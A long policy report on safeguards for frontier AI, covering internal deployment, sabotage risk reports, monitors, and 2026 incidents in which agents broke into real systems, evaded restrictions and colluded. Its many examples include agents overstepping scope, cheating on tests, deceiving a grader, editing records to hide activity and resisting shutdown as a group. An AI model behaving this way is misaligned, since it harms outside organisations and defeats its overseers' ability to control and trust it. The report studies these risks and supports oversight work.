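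The disadvantage is that outsiders can't check the decision. METR could examine an acceleration that had already appeared in Anthropic's data, but the new finding relies on forecasts. METR says Anthropic's redactions kept it from describing forecasts about future models. In the filing, Anthropic doesn't say which models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects.

The policy adds several safeguards at this threshold beyond those for chatbot misuse. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development, have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by employees and models, and run ambitious research projects on security. After the November finding, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications", according to the filing.

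### Risks named in law

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can use to show that they comply with the AI Act, specifies four systemic risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's governance framework lists the same four. Companies that sign the code must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights. Meta declined to sign the code.

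California's SB 53, also called the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, defines catastrophic risk by the size of the harm and the way it happens. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than a billion dollars' worth of property. The model must also have contributed in one of these ways:

- It gave expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon.
- It acted without meaningful human oversight and carried out a cyberattack, or did something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
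- It evaded the control of its developer or user.

New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to follow the Californian definition closely.

Only the first of these is mainly about a person misusing a chatbot. The cyber clause applies only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so it covers an agent that hacks on its own but not a criminal who directs a model through each step of a hack. California's law therefore focuses on autonomous cyberattacks, which critics say developers' tests miss.

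The single-incident requirement makes it harder for slow or diffuse risks to qualify. Gradual disempowerment could hardly qualify, because no single event would cause the deaths or the damage. Harm from many interacting agents might qualify if it caused a single disaster, such as a collapse of the power grid, but thousands of small losses would not. Manipulation is not on California's list.

A law can lead a company to list a risk without leading to a test for it. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework in 2025, then named harmful manipulation in the document it wrote for regulators, which still sets no risk tiers for it. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and says it may change substantially. Google DeepMind has set a threshold for manipulation, so setting one is possible and OpenAI has chosen not to.

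### Grades from outside

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes an index in which independent experts grade the companies. Across its editions, the companies have scored lowest on existential safety, which covers their plans for keeping AI under control once it matches or exceeds human abilities. These low grades on the most extreme risks fit the critics' complaint.

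The experts rely heavily on public documents, however, so the grades partly measure how much a company discloses. A developer with strong but secret safeguards would score badly, and one with a well-written framework could score better than its practices deserve. A company could also get a low grade for existential safety whether it ignored the problem or worked hard on it, because nobody yet knows how to solve it.

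## Are models used inside AI companies less guarded than released ones?

A capability threshold is useful only if the developer tests for it in time. Developers and outside evaluators have mostly tested models shortly before public release, but by then employees may have been using them for months. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, according to Apollo Research's report *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025). Internal use gets much more attention now than it did in early 2025, but outsiders still can't check how strong most of the safeguards are.

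### Why a test before release can come too late

In one hypothetical case, a company finishes training a model in January and plans to release it in June. Engineers start using it immediately because it is better than anything else they have. By February it is writing code for the software that will train its successor, and by March it is running experiments on its own. For this work it needs permission to read and change the company's code and start jobs on its computers. In May, pre-release tests show that the model sometimes sabotages its work while appearing helpful. The company can cancel the release, but it also has to search four months of code, experiments and training data for damage.

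METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued in January 2025 that a powerful model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Thieves could steal it, employees could secretly misuse it, or it could pursue goals nobody intended, perhaps even during training. Testing before sale suits cars and toys because they mainly endanger their users, but METR pointed out that society demands strong security for research on dangerous pathogens long before anyone uses the results. METR still considered pre-release tests necessary, but it wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest. It also called for better monitoring inside the companies and stronger whistleblower protections.

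Internal use has some safety advantages over release. A company knows who its employees are, can record everything a model does for them, and can withdraw the model at once. A few months of limited use can also expose problems before millions of people get access.

Stix and colleagues gave two reasons to doubt that companies would make full use of these advantages. Unlike safeguards on a public product, those on an internal tool do little to protect the company's reputation or attract customers. Safeguards can also make a model less capable, which matters to researchers racing competitors. Companies already experiment with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones, and are too easy to misuse for public release. However, Stix and colleagues had no public evidence about the permissions companies grant internal models, and presented weaker internal safeguards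 as a plausible guess.

### Apollo's two scenarios

In the first of the report's two main scenarios, a company tells a model to improve AI research. The model cuts the cost of training to a third, so the company gives it more computing power and more independence. Then ethics reviews and legal checks start to slow it down. Each time the model gets around one, its results improve, which reinforces the behaviour. Eventually it seeks resources and avoids oversight by habit, and by then it may also be training its successors. It might hide copies of itself, tamper with monitoring or sabotage the safety research that could expose it.

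For this to happen, training must produce a model with lasting goals that its developer did not intend, the model must be able to conceal those goals and have broad permissions, and the company's monitoring must fail. As of April 2025, the evidence for concealment came from controlled experiments, in which models schemed incompetently.

In the second scenario, a few people at the top of a company have sole access to an AI system far better than anyone else's, and they use it to gain economic or political power, in the extreme case through a coup. This could happen even if the model isn't misaligned. Outsiders might not notice the system's progress, because better software doesn't require new data centres that they could see.

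In April 2025, Stix and colleagues used a short calculation to illustrate how much AI systems could speed up algorithmic progress. They assumed that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so that the same result needs only a third as much computing power a year later. If AI systems doing the research raised the yearly gain to ninefold, a year's progress at the old rate would take six months, because the square root of nine is three. They call this tripling the rate of progress, but in calendar time it is a doubling. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is also a doubling, though of AI progress as a whole, and the company told investors in November 2026 that it had met the threshold. The calculation is therefore close to what Anthropic now expects of its own research.

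A safeguard against the first scenario may be useless against the second. Monitoring software that alerts the company's leaders can help them stop a disobedient model, but it won't stop the leaders from misusing one. Stix and colleagues therefore recommend an internal oversight board, rules about who may use which model, and regular disclosure to government agencies. They also recommend testing models for scheming before internal use and drawing up emergency plans jointly with governments.

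### How much of the work AI now does

Anthropic reported that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase, according to Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*. The company also reported that its engineers were producing about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

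Anthropic's models also do more and more of its research, including work meant to make AI safer. In an October 2026 stock-market filing, the company warned that misbehaviour by models it uses internally could undermine this research or introduce vulnerabilities into the training of later models, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*. Business Standard notes that AI systems still can't develop their successors entirely on their own.

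The figures for code don't measure danger directly. Much of the code may be routine, and careful engineers may have read all of it. But an engineer who merges eight times as much code without spending more time on review can give each line only an eighth as much attention. Stix and colleagues had warned that AI could write code faster than people could check it.

The best models may also stay inside the companies for longer. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen anonymous sources familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said that the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and that staff were discussing whether to reserve future models for internal use. The companies have announced no such policy, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it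 safe." If the companies did adopt one, they would never have to run the tests or publish the system cards that are required only when a model is publicly released.

### What laws and frameworks require

California's SB 53 explicitly covers internal use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026), an ICML workshop paper, quotes the relevant clauses. The law requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. The framework must also describe how they review their safeguards when they decide to release a model or use it extensively inside the company.

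SB 53 also requires these developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies (Mayer Brown, 2025). A company that reports a serious incident must state whether it involved internal use, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the law. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements for frameworks and quarterly summaries. The EU's Code of Practice asks developers to describe how they have used a model and expect to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

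These rules answer part of the complaint that regulators ignore everything before release, but they are much weaker on detail. An analysis for the California State Assembly observed that SB 53 sets no specific standards for what companies disclose about their handling of catastrophic risk. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of its attorney general. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains that regulators face a circular problem, because they need information about internal models to oversee them, but only oversight could force the companies to provide it.

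Company policies have moved in the same direction as the laws. Anthropic has a sabotage threshold, and OpenAI has separate safeguards for internal deployment. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledged that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable.

### Anthropic's risk reports

In 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would commit sabotage. It considered nine ways a model could do this, including deliberately doing poor safety research, planting weaknesses in code, poisoning the training data of later models and keeping an unauthorised copy of itself running inside the company. Anthropic rated the overall risk very low because Opus 4 often failed at tasks that took more than tens of minutes of independent work, could not reliably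 hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and probably had no stable dangerous goals.

Anthropic gave METR its unredacted sabotage risk report, other internal documents and interviews with key employees. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with the report's conclusion but was less sure about some of the reasoning. Its main objection was that a model might act on bad goals almost by instinct, without writing down any reasoning that a monitor could catch. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed three and nine, partly because Anthropic revised its report in response. METR also judged that Anthropic's redactions were reasonable, which readers of the public version could not check.

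One part of the 2025 argument relied on Opus 4 being bad at long tasks, and it no longer holds because newer models are much better at them. The August 2026 risk report therefore relies on other claims. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that a model has undetected, severe misalignment that affects all its behaviour, but thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if one did. The case for safety thus depends more on the models being trustworthy than on the company's ability to contain one that isn't. Anthropic also considers less pervasive kinds of misalignment more likely to cause catastrophic harm in internal use than in external use.

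The August report also covers models that Anthropic had not released and describes a review before internal deployment, much as METR had asked for in January 2025. One unreleased model, Model 2, was more capable than any Anthropic had released and was heavily used inside the company, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). After several cyber incidents, Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low" for a group of risks that includes models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions.

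A review before internal use can still be brief. Charnock and colleagues mention that Anthropic set aside 24 hours to stress-test the alignment of Claude Mythos Preview before wide internal deployment. A day may be enough to find blatant misbehaviour, but some of the tasks that companies now give their models take longer.

METR's *Progress Report* (June 2026) says that agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly have started a small operation without human permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation.

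### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model that the company had given to a limited group of employees. The model could work on its own for very long periods and had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. When earlier models met a restriction, they usually stopped and went back to the user, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. OpenAI's existing pre-deployment tests had not revealed this, so the company suspended access and rebuilt the safeguards.

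The old controls checked one action at a time, so a model could get past them with a series of steps that each looked harmless but together led to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI's new monitor reviews the whole sequence and can pause the session until the user has looked at it. OpenAI also turned the failures it observed into new tests. The model had been worse at remembering its instructions during long tasks, so the company trained it to retain them.

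Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. But OpenAI designed the safeguards with these failures in mind, so the replay probably overestimates how well they would handle new ones. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after access resumed.

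The episode supports both sides of the argument about internal use. Monitoring worked well enough for OpenAI to notice the problem and withdraw the model, which would have been harder with a public product. But the company discovered the model's behaviour on its own systems. If the first serious failure had been irreversible, such as a leak of the model's weights, a pause would have come too late.

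Safeguards for internal deployment also don't cover the training and evaluation that come before it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being evaluated, not doing ordinary work for employees. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because an internal research model had broken through its network isolation, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026). OpenAI now requires the environments in which it trains frontier models to be cut off from the internet, a precaution against the kind of misbehaviour during training that METR warned about in 2025.

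### What outsiders still cannot see

Charnock and colleagues propose a list of facts that developers should disclose about internal models, covering their capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. They include models that customers can also use, because the same model may have far more access inside the company than outside it. Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of the models changed significantly. The paper gives priority to four questions:

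- What worrying behaviour does the company monitor, and what will it do if it finds some?
- How do the internal models' capabilities differ from those of the public ones?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What proportion of changes to the software and data used for training does a human expert review, and how?

Anthropic's risk report and OpenAI's July post each answer parts of the first three, but only for one company and in different formats. The quarterly summaries under SB 53 could make comparisons easier, but they are confidential. Charnock and colleagues accept some secrecy, since details of a monitoring system could help a thief or a misaligned model evade it. They suggest publishing an overview and giving the rest to regulators or trusted evaluators. They concede that a report is hard to verify without access to the models and the systems around them. They think developers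 have little incentive to mislead, because a published claim could later prove false, but that deterrent works only if someone finds out.

Even an honest company may not know everything its models do. In its October filing, Anthropic acknowledged that its monitoring does not cover every internal deployment and may miss subtle misbehaviour, according to IBTimes UK. The danger depends on what the unmonitored models are allowed to do. A monitoring gap is much less worrying for a tool that summarises meetings than for an agent that edits training data.

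The fourth question is most relevant to Apollo's first scenario. If Claude writes over 80% of the code, it matters a great deal whether experts review nearly all the changes that affect training or only a small sample. Neither SB 53 nor the EU code requires a company to publish the share that experts review. To assess the second scenario, outsiders would need to know who can use the most capable models and whether anyone independent reviews what they do with them. Charnock and colleagues include access in their full list, but not among the four priorities.

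## Are AI agents that act beyond their instructions under-guarded?

In 2026, AI agents broke into the computers of several organisations while working on legitimately assigned tasks. In the best-documented cases, the task was to attack a made-up target, and the agents also attacked real ones. The safeguards that failed were mostly ordinary, such as closing a network connection or reading the logs, so this risk was under-guarded at least until that summer. The companies have made many repairs since, but it is less clear how well they work.

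### How an agent leaves its task

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to get a failing program to pass its tests by morning. The fault is in a database that belongs to another team, and the agent has a password that works for both systems. During training, it earned a reward whenever a program passed its tests, no matter how. So it edits the other team's records, the tests pass, and the agent reports that the job is finished.

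An easier task would have given the agent no reason to look elsewhere. A password with narrower access or a network that separated the two systems would have kept it out of the database. The training is harder to fix, because a grader that checks only the result can't tell an honest solution from a trick. Developers can also grade the method, but then somebody has to foresee the tricks or read very long transcripts.

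The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports that every model it checked for cheating tried to cheat. The models did not reliably admit this when asked, and their written reasoning often did not mention it.

### The cyber tests of summer 2026

Several of the break-ins happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must get into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic ran such exercises with Irregular, a security testing firm. Its Claude models were told they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had compromised real organisations. Three organisations were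 affected, and the earliest incidents dated from April.

The three models involved behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In all four of its runs, it eventually concluded in its written reasoning that the system was real, but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran during the hour or so it was online. Early in the run, it wrote in its reasoning that this would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then concluded that the internet it was using was fake, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it worked out that the company was real.

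Anthropic is somewhat encouraged that its newest model was the one that stopped, though it concedes that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but the total includes every run in which Claude could have got online. Many of those presumably never offered an open route, so the rate among runs that did must be higher. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, Anthropic later disclosed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 read a user's personal information on an outside system after its attempts to abort had failed.

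Other companies had similar incidents. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models, also in a test at Irregular, had exploited a real website whose address matched the name of a fictional target. The model then found and used credentials for operating the site. Irregular told OpenAI about related incidents with other developers' models in the same environment. Reuters reported on 5 August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing. Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* mentions an unsanctioned attempt to hack a nonprofit with Google's Gemini agents.

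AISI, by contrast, had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools. It ran one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in ten of those runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a public software project and invented several people to vouch for it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

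Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%), and the other five models took none in their 44 runs. Some agents found and reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind, so the runs were not independent and the 21% is less reliable than it looks.

The task also encouraged rule-breaking. In several runs, a mistake in the instructions implied that no permitted solution existed, and AISI thinks near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules. It doesn't think this fully explains the behaviour, since some agents overstepped even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI also hadn't told the agents not to deceive people or what internet use was allowed. It had assumed that models with safety training didn't need such instructions.

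### Overreach, power-seeking and loss of control

All of this is overreach, which means exceeding the authorised scope to finish an assigned task. Once an overreaching agent has found the hidden text, it has no further use for the accounts it opened. A power-seeking agent would gain money, access, computing power or copies of itself for use beyond the task, so it would try to keep them after the task ended.

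Anthropic saw no evidence that any model in its incidents was pursuing a goal of its own, and none of the models copied itself out or deliberately tried to escape its test environment. It considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. That seems right for most of them, but Anthropic judged the models' motives partly from their written reasoning. AISI found that models often cheat without mentioning it in their reasoning, which weakens this evidence.

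The two kinds of behaviour can also look alike for a while, because money and access help with almost any difficult task. Mythos 5 tried and failed to get funds in several ways so that it could pay for a phone number. It needed the number to get an email address, and the email address to publish its package. A case from 2025 is harder to classify. Hindustan Times reported that researchers working with ROME, an Alibaba agent model, noticed it trying to mine cryptocurrency without permission.

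Full loss of control would be much worse than either. A UN scientific panel defined it in September as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The AISI incident fell far short of this, since AISI stopped all its runs within an hour of the security alert. Others use the term more loosely. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 11.3 "loss-of-control incidents" a day in the 30 days to 7 August, up from a previous peak of 10.5 in March. The count depends on what people report, so part of the rise may come from greater attention after the attack on Hugging Face.

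To stay out of human control for long, an agent would probably have to keep itself running on computers that its developer can't switch off. AISI tests some of the necessary skills, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) shows that success rates on its self-replication tests rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025. AISI cautioned that these were controlled tests and that models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions. The tests also don't measure whether models are inclined to replicate themselves. Still, the 60% figure predates Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and an agent pursuing a very long task could use these skills to keep going without wanting power for its own sake.

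### Tests with the safeguards off

Released models usually come with filters that block hacking. In the four best-documented sets of tests, the testers removed or reduced those filters to measure what the models could do without them.

| Test | Internet access | Filters against hacking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, April to July 2026 | Open by mistake | Off | Break-ins at three organisations |
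| OpenAI's models at Irregular, July 2026 | Open by mistake | Reduced | One real website exploited |
| AISI's 122 runs, July 2026 | Open on purpose | Off | 19 unsanctioned actions |
| AISI's simulation with GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Simulated | Off | Complete attack in 29.2% of runs |

These results are therefore poor evidence about public products. They show how often a model tries something, but the danger to outsiders also depends on how often the filters miss it. If a model attempted an attack in 29.2% of situations and the filters missed one attempt in a hundred, an attack would get through in about 0.3% of situations. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what its models did.

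These incidents are much better evidence about the tests themselves. Developers have to test powerful models without filters, or they won't know what the filters must stop. Isolation is then nearly the only protection for outsiders, and at Irregular it failed for more than one company. Anthropic's models had also kept their safety training, which is supposed to make a model behave well without supervision, so switching off the filters doesn't excuse the failure of that training.

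After the summer, AISI moved this kind of testing into a simulation. A language model played the whole outside world, so nothing the agent did could reach real systems, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). A supply-chain attack slips harmful code into software that other people will install. GPT-5.5 never completed one, GPT-5.6 Sol did in 6.3% of runs, and the newer GPT-6 Astra did in 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

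Astra often asked for permission before acting, which neither of the older models ever did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply probably wasn't written by a human. Asking is an improvement, but it only helps if a person answers. AISI's main reservation is that the model may have behaved differently because it spotted signs of a simulation.

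OpenAI's system card, by contrast, describes Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in one of the company's tests, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. Both sets of results can be correct, because AISI deliberately looked for failures. It drew on earlier incidents, and in the example that Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* describes, the model proposed its attack after receiving a summary of failed attempts. A model may behave worse when it is stuck than on typical tasks. A test with no failures also doesn't rule out rare ones. If a model passes 100 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%.

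### Government websites and consumer products

Some incidents began without an order to hack anything. In September, OpenAI disclosed that agents searching US government websites over the summer had gone beyond what people had asked of them. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that agents found keys for retrieving data from the Department of Education and, in another case, posted information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet. All the information was already public. Transluce, an AI evaluator, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack the Department of Education's site. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

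The Australian case was more serious. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese confirmed in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and accessed both public and non-public files.

According to Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*, Anthropic disclosed on 9 October that its agents had also sent a false murder tip to the police in Philadelphia, submitted a federal form against instructions, and exploited a flaw in a state website to get data without paying. A filter against hacking might have stopped the last of these, but it would not be designed to block a message to the police.

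On 18 November, OpenAI described an agent that wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. OpenAI suspects, but is not sure, that the behaviour came from training models to resist prompt injection (hidden instructions that outsiders plant in text an agent reads). If so, training meant to protect the agent from attackers made it less reliable.

Consumer agents have also caused problems in ordinary use, though the harms were small. Employees at Meta complained that the company's agent, Muse, had read private messages in the Signal app without their permission. A Meta spokesman called these isolated incidents and attributed some of the reports to the model making things up. NewCore, which sells security for AI agents and so has an interest in publicising such incidents, found that two of xAI's Grok Bot agents tried a total of 31 times in five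 days to get into apps on its employees' accounts, although one owner had told the bot four times not to act on its own. None of the attempts exposed employee data.

Agents can also be blamed for failures they didn't cause. After technical failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator in November, the homeland security secretary passed on a suggestion that superintelligent AI might be responsible. Investigators and the companies traced the failures to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*.

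### Repairs after the incidents

The companies did study loss of control before 2026, as Anthropic's pilot sabotage report and OpenAI's research categories show. But research on models that scheme against their developers was little help when a tester left a network open and nobody read the logs.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The transcripts of the earliest had been available since April. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything either. AISI was already using finer network controls in all its other evaluations, and says it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. A little extra effort would have removed a lot of risk, so the pathway was probably neglected as well as under-guarded. Hindsight makes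 this look easier than it was, since everyone knew what to search for after OpenAI's disclosure, but checking whether an isolated computer can reach the internet was not a new idea.

The organisations responded quickly once they knew about the incidents. Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, and later temporarily halted some training and made organisational changes, according to OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). AISI is adding monitoring that can block an agent during a test, and now requires a specific justification for internet access. OpenAI paused training twice. After the first pause, it restarted its large training run on 28 August under new security requirements but kept some smaller experiments on hold.

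The second pause, after a research model got through its network isolation, lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and they succeeded by using previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these flaws and said it had found no trivial way for an agent to reach the internet undetected by its monitors. It expects to have to pause again.

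Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two reviewers had not verified the fixes by 22 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

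On the whole, the companies seem to have responded seriously but late, mostly after others had already been harmed. The strongest evidence in their favour is that OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI did so because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, about two weeks before AISI published its first results on the model, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The model solved AISI's hardest hacking challenge in five hours and 18 minutes, for about $50. AISI had expected the challenge to last for months. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the test measured whether models with their safeguards disabled could find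 their own way into a well-designed network. It did not measure whether GPT-6.2 Astra stays within its instructions, the problem that had stopped GPT-6.1.

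## Are groups of interacting agents under-guarded?

A test of whether one model follows its instructions can't show what a thousand copies of it will do together. In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another took part in an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's safeguards against this were clearly too weak, and system cards included almost no tests of groups. It is harder to judge how much more dangerous a group is than its members would be separately, and how much effort the problem deserves depends on that.

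### Why safe agents can form an unsafe group

Two agents that keep a website running could each be built to shut down when an engineer asks and to restart the other if it stops responding. Each would pass a shutdown test on its own, but together they would be hard to stop, because whenever the engineer switched one off, the other would restart it. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that agents can resist correction as a group even if each accepts it individually. Anderson is a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, which works on the risks of interacting AI systems.

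A group can also do things that its members would refuse to do alone. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers it called GTG-1002 had used Claude for espionage. They had Claude divide the campaign into harmless-looking tasks, which other Claude agents carried out. According to Anderson, this got the work past the models' refusals and Anthropic's monitoring. People directed the attack, so it was misuse and not disobedience by the agents. But a monitor that follows one agent at a time would also miss a harmful task that agents divided up themselves.

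Copies of one model may also fail together. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies and each has a 0.1% chance of misbehaving on a given day, so that one copy a day misbehaves on average. If the failures are independent, the company will almost never see more than five on the same day. If they all have the same trigger, such as a misleading file that every copy reads, all 1,000 copies will misbehave together on an average of one day in 1,000, and none will on the other days. A test of a single copy would give the same 0.1% in both cases. Anderson thinks developers underestimate this danger. He recommends monitoring a group with a model from a different family, since a closely related model might react to the same trigger.

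*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, which Lewis Hammond and colleagues published in February 2025, distinguishes three ways for a group to fail:

- Miscoordination: agents with the same goal get in each other's way. Two purchasing agents at one shop notice the same shortage and each order 500 boxes, so 1,000 arrive.
- Conflict: agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Two agents that book an operating theatre for different hospital departments keep cancelling each other's bookings.
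- Collusion: agents cooperate where people need them to compete or work independently. Pricing agents at rival petrol stations settle on high prices.

For Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers set up a conflict by giving three Claude agents incompatible instructions for the same software project and telling none of them about the others. According to *When AI Agents Clash*, the agents took each other's interference as deliberate obstruction and began disabling one another's accounts. Some escalated to self-copying malware.

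Claude lied, threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated market in which AI-run businesses compete. Anthropic blamed business-specific training and training meant to stop hostile agents from exploiting Claude. When it left out both for Claude Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. It is encouraging that a developer can correct such behaviour so easily, but the result also means that protecting an agent from other agents can make it more aggressive towards them.

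Hammond and colleagues also describe seven conditions that make these failures more likely:

- Agents have different information and can mislead each other.
- Dense connections let a small error spread widely.
- Training or competition favours agents with harmful traits.
- Agents react to each other so fast that they set off feedback loops, as trading programs can in a market crash.
- Agents can't make promises that others have reason to trust.
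- The group develops goals or abilities that no member has.
- Attackers find new openings, because one compromised agent can mislead the rest.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden text. Some of the tasks are impossible, though the test's designers didn't intend this. OpenAI later found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had not been solved by any model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other.

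The agents had started contacting each other before the test. OpenAI trains its models to share work with other agents through an official collaboration tool. In May, during a training run without that tool, an agent that lacked a file left a note in a shared store of software packages, asking for it. Other agents found the note and started leaving their own. OpenAI believes that the behaviour began with training on the official tool and that later training reinforced it. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

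On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the store as a message board, and advised that the run could continue. A week later, the agents' traffic crashed the store. OpenAI took it offline, discovered that agents had gained administrator rights, fixed the flaws it had found, and resumed testing on 7 July with an empty store. The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know how much the agents were communicating.

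By 8 July, agents had found another way to leave messages. One of them, stuck on an impossible task, posted asking for help, and 53 agents posted 1,188 messages within three hours. OpenAI later invited three investigators from METR and Redwood Research to study the transcripts at its offices for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that by 13 July there were about 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files.

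Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the hidden text for any task. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would check their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified flaw. OpenAI wasn't running that check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed. Instead, hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to deceive the grader.

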